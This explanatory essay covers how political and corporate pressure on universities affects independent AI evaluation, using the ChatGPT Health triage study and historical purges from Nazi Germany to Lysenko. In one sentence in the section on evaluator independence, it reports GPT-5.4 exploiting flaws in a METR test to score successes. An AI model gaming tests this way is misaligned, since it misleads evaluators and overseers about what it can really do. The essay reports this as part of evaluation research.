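# Political pressure on universities and the independence of AI evaluation research

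## What independent AI evaluation is and what universities contribute

AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it fails and what harm it may cause. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Governments use them to decide what to buy, promote or regulate, and a hospital or school may want them before it trusts a product with patients or pupils. Developers do most of the testing themselves. The rest comes from firms and non-profit organisations invited by developers, from government institutes, and from university researchers.

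An evaluation is independent when its authors choose the question and method and publish the result without undue influence from the developer, the funder or the state. Universities have long had rules to protect this kind of independence when a scholar's conclusions displease someone powerful. But their researchers depend on governments for grants and visas, and on AI companies for access to the systems they test. Political pressure on universities can therefore affect AI evaluation even when no official is thinking about AI.

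### One test, from question to publication

In January 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, wanted to know whether it would tell a person with a medical emergency to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ran their test within days of the launch. (Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency.)

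The team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 cases had 16 variants, for a total of 960 prompts. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether they included a remark such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious, and in whether they included an obstacle such as poor insurance. The researchers entered each prompt through the product's web interface in a new conversation so that nothing carried over.

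Three physicians had independently rated every case on a four-step scale, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), using published clinical guidelines. For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring steps. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of the same four letters, which left little room for dispute when the team compared its answers with the physicians' ratings.

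Among cases with a single right answer, the chatbot was correct on 93% of semi-urgent cases, 48% of emergencies and 35% of non-urgent cases. In 33 of 64 emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But in a further test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it never rated a case as less urgent than it was. In a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in February, and the authors placed the vignettes, prompts and responses in a public archive.

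Outsiders could have changed the outcome at each of these steps. A funder with no interest in consumer chatbots could have left the question unasked. A grant rule against comparing patients by race would have cut the 16 variants to eight. OpenAI could have closed the researchers' accounts, and a sponsor with a veto could have held back the paper. Influence over scoring is harder to see, because small decisions about format can change the headline score a lot.

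A group at Macquarie University in Sydney reused the archive and found that the 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes covering two conditions, and that 28 of the 33 errors concerned the same asthma attack. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave those four vignettes to six other models. With the original exam-style prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the cases were written in a patient's own words, the rate was 50% if the models answered in prose and 21% if they answered with a single letter. Every prose answer counted as a miss advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring procedure converted to a C.

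An OpenAI spokesperson had raised a related objection, saying the study did not represent the way people use ChatGPT, according to Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that tidy vignettes should instead make the product look better than it would in real use, because real patients leave things out. The Macquarie group answers that a real patient can also reply to a question, and in 60% of the prose answers the advice depended on something the patient was to check or report. On this point the critics seem right, and 52% is a poor estimate of how often the product fails in ordinary use. However, the Macquarie group did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and its work does not address the finding about the crisis banner. The group could examine the dispute only because Ramaswamy and colleagues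 had released their materials.

### What outside testers add

OpenAI had its own health benchmark (a standard set of test questions), which included emergency triage. Mount Sinai researchers contributed a test of the finished product, including its banner, under conditions they described as untested for ChatGPT Health. One condition was the inclusion of a friend's opinion. In borderline cases, remarks of that kind raised the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%.

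In a randomised study, also in *Nature Medicine*, Oxford researchers found a different failure when they had participants consult a chatbot about medical scenarios. Participants identified the condition only about a third of the time, Riddle reported, and 43% made the right decision about what to do next. The models had done well on the scenarios alone, but accuracy fell sharply once real users supplied the information, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco. A developer that tests a model by giving it complete cases directly would not see this drop. OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. Companies will often be able to give that reply, because academic publication is slow and models change quickly.

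Outside research can also show that a product is not at fault. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave models the same asthma case and varied only the answer format. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could use its own words. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0 and 25. Two models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each recommended emergency care in all 25 runs with both formats.

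Outside testing can also compare competing products on the same test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on respiratory questions. In the high-risk cases, under-triage ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) covers 15 products and 112 vignettes. The chatbots missed 23 emergencies, each time with high confidence, so a user could not have distinguished the bad answers from the good ones by how sure they sounded.

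Publishing an evaluation does not guarantee that the company will respond. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, collects 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the paper's test for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of those faults without saying so.

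### Four kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ less in technique than in who pays them, who lets them at the system and who can stop them publishing.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Contractor or invited non-profit | The developer, or donors and foundations | The developer, by agreement | Whoever the agreement names |
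| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, largely by voluntary agreement | The institute and its ministry, within any agreement with the developer |
| University group | The university and outside grants, sometimes from companies | Nobody in particular for a product on sale, within its terms of use; the developer for anything deeper | The authors and a journal |

Most of the evaluations that AI developers report are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and classes 68% as internal. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), these tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to deploy with it. This means that a company is judging its own model with tests it designed itself.

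Developers give sensible reasons for inviting outside evaluators. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation", and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, mentions added expertise and independence of method. Developers also have secrets and security to protect, and they cite this as grounds for setting conditions. They remain in charge, since outside engagements typically happen when a company opts in or pays for them, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are bodies that a state would license or designate to check AI systems against stated safety requirements.

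Evaluators that AI companies invite to test their systems may be only partly independent of those companies. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, is funded mainly by donations and reports that it has taken no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information and did not require approval of the text. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes more restrictive contracts, with exit clauses that let a developer withhold adverse findings, so the public learns only that a review took place. Publication rights are already in dispute for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

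Government institutes have public money and often good access to companies' models, but they answer to a minister and mostly have no right to that access. Safety testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest body of this kind in the country, is part of a government department. In 2024 it published results for five language models without naming them. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticised this practice in *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project that tested 24 named models on five public safety benchmarks.

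University groups usually have the least access to AI companies and the most freedom to publish. They also know the settings where people use AI. The Mount Sinai team, for example, needed physicians who could identify an emergency, but it didn't need unpublished information from OpenAI.

### The parts of independence

Independence has four parts: freedom to choose the question, freedom to choose the method, freedom to publish the findings, and the means to repeat the work. An evaluator can have some of these without the others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that independence requires the practical capability to run and rerun tests and the institutional continuity to continue testing, as well as freedom of judgement and publication.

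Their leading example is a 2025 international exercise in which government institutes tested AI agents together. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the authors found no record of Kenya running the models. They found the same weakness in twelve African evaluation projects, where a team that designed its own test but did not control the computing power, money or model access was at most partly independent. A university that loses a grant halfway through a study is in much the same position.

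Repeating a test is also hard because a company can alter the model behind a product without notice, so a second run may examine a different system. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British institute, shows that statistical analysis of a model's answers can help detect such a change, though this does not restore access to the old model.

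An evaluator can properly take a developer's advice and still be free to choose its own methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) rightly points out that a weak set-up understates what a model can do. In one British test of hacking ability, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Human review can also lower a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 after discounting successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test. An evaluator who ignored such expertise would do worse work. The developer's influence becomes undue when it can insist on its advice, or when an evaluator who refuses it loses access or pay. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that third-party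 evaluators have proposed minimum conditions on these matters, including model access, payment that depends on the outcome, and recusal.

### Academic freedom, autonomy and tenure

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to research, teach and publish within their competence without punishment for their conclusions. Institutional autonomy is a university's power to decide its own appointments, teaching, research and governance. The two often support each other, but they can conflict. An autonomous university may punish its own critics, and a scholar may need a court or a ministry for protection. Tenure is an academic appointment that can be ended only for stated causes and after a fair procedure. It protects academic freedom in practice by making it difficult to dismiss someone for an unwelcome result.

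The modern American forms of academic freedom and tenure come from two documents. In 1915 the newly founded American Association of University Professors (AAUP) issued a declaration that borrowed from the German ideal of free teaching and inquiry. It claimed freedom for professors in research, in the classroom and in public speech. It addressed interference by trustees and wealthy donors at least as much as by governments. Stanford had forced out the economist Edward Ross in 1900 after its co-founder, Jane Stanford, objected to his opinions. In 1940 the AAUP and an association of colleges agreed on a shorter statement. It limited probation to seven years, after which a university could dismiss a professor only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency. The statement binds universities that write its terms into their contracts and rules.

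Neither document requires anyone to fund a particular study, and tenure protects only tenured faculty. The ChatGPT Health study's lead author was an instructor, a junior rank, and its second author was a first-year medical student, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### Routes of pressure, and what history can show

Evaluations can come under pressure in six ways. A government can remove people through dismissals or loyalty tests. It can let them keep their jobs but dictate which questions they may ask or which answers they may give. It can cut funding for a topic, or threaten a whole university by freezing grants unrelated to the disputed research. Researchers with insecure jobs or visas may drop a risky project before anyone objects to it, for example when a contract is about to expire. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which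 people avoid lawful research or speech because they fear a penalty. Finally, AI companies can withdraw access, computing power or funding without any government involvement.

All of these powers have ordinary uses. Elected governments must choose what to fund, and universities must be able to dismiss someone who fabricates data. A measure threatens independence when it depends on what a researcher has concluded or seems likely to conclude. The stated reason for a measure does not always show whether this is the case.

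Past cases in which states coerced scientists are useful because their consequences have had time to appear. Historians can establish who lost a post, read officials' letters, compare the output of damaged departments with those the state left alone, and follow students over decades. This evidence can show how a form of pressure works, who gives in first, and what harm the losses do.

We can infer little from the same evidence about how likely any of this is today. Historians study the disasters more than the threats that came to nothing, so a collection of famous cases doesn't show how often such threats led to disaster. A dictatorship that jailed scientists also differs from a government that cancels grants and then has to defend itself in court, and similar methods don't make the outcomes equally likely. Geneticists whose ministry banned a theory could still, in principle, breed flies,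 but AI evaluators usually study a system that a private company owns and can change overnight.

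## Dismissals and loyalty tests

A government can remove critics from a university by dismissing them or by demanding an oath that they will refuse to sign. To dismiss people, officials have to decide whom to remove. With an oath, scholars identify themselves by declining to sign, and their refusal becomes the grounds for removing them. Officials can use either method without reading any research, but both can damage research because students lose supervisors and projects lose people who knew how to run them.

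### Germany, 1933

The National Socialists passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service on 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power. The law covered most German professors because they were civil servants, and further ordinances extended it to other university staff. One paragraph forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" into retirement. A decree then defined the phrase to include anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent, so baptised Christians lost their posts too. Another paragraph allowed the state to dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty, and the government expelled all Communist Party members.

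The law at first exempted Jewish officials who had served since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The Reich citizenship laws of 1935 ended that exemption. Many of the exempt officials had already left their posts by then, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber.

The sociologist Edward Hartshorne counted 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15% of the 7,266 researchers at German universities. *Peer Effects in Science* (2008), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, reports that in those two years physics lost 13.6% of its researchers, chemistry 13.1% and mathematics 18.3%. Most of these people were victims of racial persecution and had criticised nobody. One historian estimates that about 79% of the mathematicians who lost their posts were Jewish. The German case is therefore good evidence of what happens to science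 when a state removes scientists, but not of how well a state can pick out the inconvenient ones.

The losses were uneven. Of 33 mathematics departments, 15 lost nobody in 1933 and 1934, while Berlin lost 5 of its 13 professors and Göttingen lost 10 of its 17. When the education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked the mathematician David Hilbert at a banquet in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was faring without Jewish influence, Hilbert is said to have answered that there was really none any more. The 41 mathematicians whom the state removed were on average seven years younger than the colleagues who stayed. They had written 31% of the profession's articles in leading journals, or 47% when articles are weighted by citations.

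Most of the exiles ended up in the United States, Britain, Turkey or Palestine, some with help from rescue organisations. Most of the very few who remained in Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

### Students, colleagues and buildings

The effect of a good department on the people in it is normally hard to measure. Talented students choose strong departments, so their later success may owe little to the teaching. The German dismissals make the effect easier to isolate, because they abruptly changed some departments for reasons unrelated to the ability of the students or the colleagues who stayed. Waldinger compared later outcomes in these departments with those in the others.

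His study of students, Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, covers all 690 people who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by the citations to articles that the professor had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932. A mathematician with two articles in those eight years, one cited 10 times and the other 6, scores 16 ÷ 8 = 2. A department's quality is the average score of its members, so it changes only when somebody leaves or arrives. In simplified form, his model is:

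*student's outcome = a + b × faculty quality + c × students per professor + controls + error*

Waldinger controlled for the student's sex, whether the student was foreign, the department, and the year of the doctorate. Controlling for the department removes any lasting advantage of a place like Göttingen, and controlling for the year removes anything that affected all universities at once, as most Nazi education policy did. To estimate the model, he first predicted each department's quality and crowding from the dismissals alone, then related the students' outcomes to those predictions. This leaves out differences in quality and crowding that existed for other reasons.

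The table gives his estimates of *b* for a faculty that is better by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely scores are spread).

| Outcome for the student | Average in the sample | Effect of a one-standard-deviation better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
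| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The figures also show what a student lost when a faculty's quality fell by the same amount. These effects are large, but few departments' quality fell as much as Göttingen's. In a few departments, average quality rose because the professors they lost had scored below the average.

The method assumes that students in the two groups of departments would have followed similar trends if nobody had lost a post. Waldinger reports several checks that support this, and his results were the same when he left out Jewish students, whose own persecution might have distorted the comparison. The harm also lasted beyond the first year. The state had formally retired its Jewish chair-holders and did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary, so vacancies often took years to fill.

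Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and found no sign that those who stayed produced less after losing local colleagues, even outstanding ones. The 2008 version of the paper looked specifically at colleagues in the same specialism within a department and found no sign of an effect there either.

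It did find an effect among co-authors. Losing a co-author of average quality made a scientist of average quality 12.5% less productive in physics and 16.5% less productive in chemistry. This held only if the two had written together in the previous four years. Scientists who lost a highly cited co-author also published less of the work they did without that person, so the drop was not only due to lost joint papers. The abstract of the 2012 version gives only the result for local colleagues, so the co-author figures deserve somewhat less weight. They are consistent, though, with Pierre Azoulay and colleagues' finding that life scientists published less after a prolific co-author died.

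In his third study, *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compares the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing, which destroyed university premises during the Second World War. He estimates that losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and that the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded.

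Studies of whole departments and studies of the researchers who remain measure different things, so a department could suffer for a long time even though the people left in it worked as well as before. If two of a department's ten professors write half of its papers and are forced out, its output halves even though the other eight may write as much as before. Output recovers only when the department finds two equally good replacements, which is hard after losing its best people. The students suffer most directly, because they need a supervisor far more than an established professor needs a colleague down the corridor. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, reconciles the findings in much the same way. The research it describes, on Soviet mathematicians, also found that losing colleagues at the same institution had no effect on output. The article suggests that results differ because researchers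 have meant different things by a "peer".

We can't learn from these studies which questions the remaining scientists stopped asking. A physicist who drops a politically awkward problem for a safe one may publish just as much. Waldinger chose the natural sciences partly because Nazi ideology had affected them far less than economics, psychology, history or sociology. His finding about colleagues is therefore little reassurance to researchers whose work is itself a political issue.

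### California, 1949 to 1952

The University of California's loyalty oath started as a defensive move. State senator Jack Tenney chaired the legislature's committee on un-American activities, and the university's leaders feared a constitutional amendment that would give the legislature power over the loyalty of their staff. In March 1949 the university's president, Robert Sproul, asked its governing board, the Regents, to approve an oath of their own. The Regents approved it unanimously and with little discussion, according to the Free Speech Movement Archives' *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California*. That account is sympathetic to the resisters and draws largely on a report by the AAUP, the professors' association.

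Staff already swore to support the state and federal constitutions. The new oath, as revised that June, also required them to declare that they were not members of the Communist Party. The Regents had held since 1940 that party membership was incompatible with a university post, and later explained that a scholar should have no commitments that conflict with impartial scholarship. Many professors agreed, and in a secret ballot in March 1950, 79% voted to keep Communists out of the faculty. Those who resisted mostly objected to having to swear every year to keep jobs that tenure was supposed to secure. The medieval historian Ernst Kantorowicz, who had seen similar declarations in Nazi Germany before he left, wrote a pamphlet against the oath.

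TIME reported that 13.5% of the faculty had still not signed after eight months. In February 1950 the Regents voted 12 to 6 to dismiss anyone who had not signed by the end of April. A motion to withdraw the ultimatum failed on a 10–10 tie. An alumni committee then arranged a compromise that let professors who refused to sign explain themselves to a faculty committee. The committee heard 52 people in the north of the state and recommended keeping 47. It heard 27 in the south and judged all but one loyal.

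In June the Regents dismissed 157 employees, few if any of them regular faculty, who had neither signed the oath nor asked for a hearing. On 25 August they voted 12 to 10 to dismiss the professors who still would not sign, even though committees had cleared them and the resisters had thought that clearance would settle the matter. By then only 32 of the original 62 were left. The Regents accused them of disobedience, not of being Communists, so an oath meant to find subversives had become a test of obedience to the board.

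Counts of the professors the Regents finally dismissed range from 26 to 32. The Free Speech Movement Archives also list 37 who resigned in protest and 47 scholars elsewhere who turned down appointments. Zdencanovic and Myers, in *The Challenge to University Autonomy in an Illiberal Era*, count 39 professors and 84 other staff who were dismissed or resigned. Both sources report that the university dropped 55 courses.

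Students were harmed here too. Graduate students took on extra research work and had fewer courses to choose from, according to the Daily Bruin (1998), the student newspaper at the university's Los Angeles campus. Refusing the oath could also keep a scholar from being hired in another state. Howard Greyber, a doctoral student in physics at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that his department had tried to hire the physicist Gian-Carlo Wick from Berkeley. The trustees blocked the appointment because Wick had refused the oath, and Greyber lost almost a year before he started a thesis with somebody else.

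The people who signed and then left are harder to count. David Saxon, a physicist who had refused to sign and later became the university's president, told the *Daily Bruin* that some signers moved elsewhere without giving their reasons. Wolfgang Panofsky, a rising physicist at Berkeley, signed and soon afterwards left for Stanford (Jackson, 2008, *Panofsky Agonistes*). Not every departure in those years was about the oath. A letter printed beside Greyber's corrects the belief that the oath drove out the physicist Robert Serber. He had signed it, and he left mainly because of a rift between two senior colleagues.

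The university also ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, whose employees had to sign the same text. A physicist who arrived there in June 1950 recalled in a letter (*Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics, fear—not loyalty*, Physics Today, 2009) that about 2 of some 3,000 refused to sign. Even if the recollection is imprecise, that rate is far below the 13.5% among the faculty. Los Alamos staff did secret work and had already accepted security checks, so signing an oath as well may have seemed trivial. They also had no tenure to defend and no faculty senate in which to organise.

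Twenty of the dismissed professors went to court within a week. An appeal court sided with them in 1951, holding that a political test narrower than the ordinary constitutional oath would defeat the state constitution's promise of a university free from political influence. The California Supreme Court then took over the case and also ruled for the professors in *Tolman v. Underhill* (1952), but for a different reason. The judges held that state law already fully covered loyalty oaths for public employees, so the Regents had no power to add one. They said they did not need to discuss whether the oath had violated anyone's civil rights.

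In October 1950 the legislature had passed the Levering Act, which imposed its own loyalty oath on all public employees. The professors' victory was fragile because the reasoning that defeated the Regents' oath supported the legislature's. A companion case shows how little the ruling rested on a principled objection to loyalty oaths. In that case, the California Supreme Court declined to reinstate an instructor who had signed the Regents' oath but refused the Levering oath. The Tolman professors got their posts back and, after further cases, eventually received back pay. The Regents had dropped their oath in 1951 but kept their ban on Communists.

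The Regents invoked that ban again in 1969 against Angela Davis, a philosopher on a one-year appointment at UCLA. Legal challenges and faculty support prevented them from dismissing her for party membership alone, as Zdencanovic and Myers recount. They then cited her public speeches and blocked her reappointment for a second year, which let them remove her by allowing her appointment to expire.

### Buenos Aires, 1966

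Argentine scientists lost their posts without being dismissed. General Juan Carlos Onganía seized power in June 1966, and his government regarded the public universities as centres of Marxist agitation. On 29 July it ended their self-government and placed rectors and deans under the education ministry. Staff and students occupied several University of Buenos Aires buildings in protest, and police cleared them out that night, which Argentines call the Night of the Long Batons. At the Faculty of Exact and Natural Sciences, officers formed two lines and beat people with batons as they came out between them. Warren Ambrose, a visiting mathematician from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among those hit and described the scene in a letter to *The New York Times*.

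By the usual estimate, more than 1,300 of the university's teachers then resigned, and about 300 left the country. A mass resignation is a strong protest, but it also means the government doesn't have to choose whom to dismiss.

The Instituto de Cálculo, the centre of the country's academic computing, was among the groups that broke up. Police had beaten its director, Manuel Sadosky, a mathematician and the faculty's vice-dean. The institute ran a British-built Ferranti Mercury, known as Clementina, which had started work in 1961. Its staff had written a programming language for the machine and used it for work including economic models and astronomical calculations. The faculty had also begun a degree course for programmers. Most of the institute's staff resigned in 1966. Sadosky later helped build up university computing in Uruguay.

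The computer, Clementina, survived, and other people kept it running until the early 1970s, but Argentina lost the group that knew what to do with it. This matches Waldinger's comparison of scientists with buildings, though nobody can say how much the institute would have achieved if the group had stayed. Clementina was an ageing valve machine by 1966, and the group would soon have needed money for a replacement from a government with other priorities.

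### Turkey after 2016

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army attempted a coup in which some 250 people died. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, said they had infiltrated the state, and declared a state of emergency that let it rule by decree. The government faced a real threat, but its decrees dismissed people without individual hearings, naming them in long attached lists, and barred them from public employment.

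Zdencanovic and Myers report that Turkish authorities forced more than 1,500 deans to resign, dismissed more than 6,000 academics and closed 15 private universities. Before the coup attempt, some of the dismissed academics had criticised military action against the Kurdish minority, which suggests that officials also used the emergency to settle older disputes. The president gained the power to appoint rectors, and an amendment in December 2016 barred faculty from giving statements to the press without permission.

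The Turkish state also cancelled the passports of many people it had dismissed. In one respect this was harsher than the German law of 1933, which left most of its victims free to find work abroad. A dismissed scholar without a passport could not work at a public university in Turkey or take a post in another country.

The courts acted slowly. In 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court held that convicting academics for signing a peace petition had violated their freedom of expression, and acquittals followed. The ruling did not by itself restore anybody's job, because it concerned their criminal convictions. In 2023, in *Telek and Others v. Türkiye*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had breached the rights of three dismissed academics by cancelling their passports. For two of them, who had been unable to take up doctoral studies abroad, the breach included the right to education.

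The effect of the dismissals on Turkish research is difficult to isolate. Comparing the number of papers before and after 2016 would mix the effect of the dismissals with those of the closures and travel restrictions, and the later count would include work finished earlier. Waldinger could compare departments that lost nobody with those that lost half their staff. He could also follow students to the ends of their careers, while Turkey's doctoral students of 2016 are still near the start of theirs.

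### What carries over to AI evaluation

A few people can hold much of the skill in AI evaluation, as in German mathematics. Someone has to know which failures are worth looking for, how to write cases that reveal them, and when a surprising score comes from a fault in the test. A university group with this knowledge may consist of a professor, a research engineer and some students. If the engineer leaves, the work can stop even though the professor has tenure and the computers are still there.

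Evaluators can write down much of their method, a safeguard that a supervisor in Göttingen lacked. The Macquarie researchers who re-examined the ChatGPT Health study needed only its public archive, and could have used it even if the original team had disbanded. But an archive doesn't train students, and Waldinger's largest and best-supported findings concern students. If a country lost its academic evaluators, the loss would probably be most noticeable some years later, when companies and government institutes tried to recruit.

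Evaluators can also find other work far more easily than the exiles of 1933, who had to look for scarce academic posts abroad during a depression. An AI researcher who loses a university job may be able to join a company or a non-profit in the same city, perhaps for better pay. These moves keep skilled people in the field, and the total amount of testing might even grow. But a developer decides what its own employees may publish, so an evaluator who joins one is no longer independent. Counts of people or papers would not show this change. The moves might also weaken resistance if governments ever demanded political declarations from evaluators, since the contrast between Berkeley and Los Alamos, though anecdotal, suggests that tenured faculty are more likely to resist than employees of companies or state laboratories.

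Today's pressure in democracies is much milder than most of this history. No democratic government is expelling scientists for their ancestry or dismissing thousands of academics by decree. American researchers who lose a post can sue, speak to the press and look for another job, and those who are citizens keep their passports. The recent conflict in the United States that Zdencanovic and Myers describe has mostly been over research money, and Waldinger's figures shouldn't be applied to a university that has lost a few grants.

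California is the closest comparison. Even with independent courts, a free press and an almost evenly split governing board, the professors waited almost 26 months after their dismissal for a judgment in their favor. Few AI products stay unchanged for that long.

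## Official doctrine and limits on what may be measured

A government can decide what researchers may find without removing them from their posts. It can rule out a question, prescribe a method or, at the extreme, declare a result true before anyone has tested it. The Soviet Union did the last of these with genetics, and ran a milder campaign against cybernetics that it reversed within about five years. Since 2025 the United States has used much gentler means to change the terms on which its government measures AI. China requires developers to test their chatbots for political content.

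### How Lysenko's biology became official

In the 1920s the Soviet government funded genetics generously, hoping for better crops. Nikolai Vavilov, the leading figure in the field, built a unique seed collection and a national network of breeding stations. Then Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms, harvests collapsed, and officials wanted results faster than breeders could supply them. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how a young agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, offered officials those faster results.

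Lysenko proposed chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring, so that frost would not kill the plants. He said that this technique, vernalisation, would greatly raise yields and that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Botanists had studied the technique since the nineteenth century without seeing higher yields. In November 1929 several leading breeders and plant scientists called it promising but advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. The authorities ordered farms to use it in 1931 anyway. By 1935 it had proved very laborious, and sometimes harmful because it reduced germination. Lysenko, who rejected the use of statistics, blamed enemies for the failure.

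Lysenko became president of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1938, during Stalin's Great Purge, in which the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Lysenko had power over institutes and careers, but his theory was not yet the only one allowed, and biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising him until 1948.

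In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for administrative measures against the geneticists. He also reported on a branching wheat he was breeding from seeds Stalin had given him, and promised yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, compared with 700 to 800 for ordinary wheat. Stalin answered within days that the only scientific teaching was that of Ivan Michurin, a dead fruit breeder whose name Lysenko had borrowed for his own theory. Stalin then personally reviewed Lysenko's opening speech for a special session of the academy.

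### August 1948 and the recovery

About 700 people attended the session, which ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Of 56 speakers, eight defended genetics or asked for free discussion. In his final speech, printed as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. The session had produced no new evidence about heredity, but disagreeing with Lysenko now meant disobeying the Party. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four did so later. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused. The Party expelled him, and it took him about ten years to return to science.

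On 23 August the higher education minister ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or their rank. The Academy of Sciences then issued a resolution, reproduced as *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), accusing geneticists of "fruitless experiments" and obliging biologists to "reorganize their work radically". The academy's president, Nikolai's brother, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, endorsed Lysenko in public but wrote in his diary that it was all "so sad and shameful". In return for his endorsement, he could handle the purge internally, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

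Biologists who kept their posts could no longer test Lysenko's claims properly. Officials destroyed textbooks, along with the mutant strains and preparations that geneticists needed for experiments, and Lysenko's allies took over the departments that would have judged rival work. Some breeders continued their work by disguising it. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but he told the session that his work rested on Michurin's teaching. Farms benefited from the wheat, but because Lysenko's theory got the credit, anyone who judged the theory by its reported successes would have been badly misled.

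In 1952 a botanical journal could publish an attack on Lysenko's account of species only because Stalin had allowed it. After Stalin died in 1953, more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko's dominance, and he lost the presidency of the agricultural academy. But the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept him on as an adviser. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* overstates the damage when it says all genetic research stopped until the mid-1960s, since physics institutes were hosting genetics laboratories by 1957 and the first genetics textbook since 1948 came out in 1963. Genetics returned fully to teaching only after Khrushchev fell in 1964, and the official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy until 1978.

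Public criticism of Lysenko remained off limits until the mid-1980s, nearly four decades after the session. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of Lysenko's rise that circulated underground. After it appeared in English, the authorities held him in a psychiatric hospital and later expelled him, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

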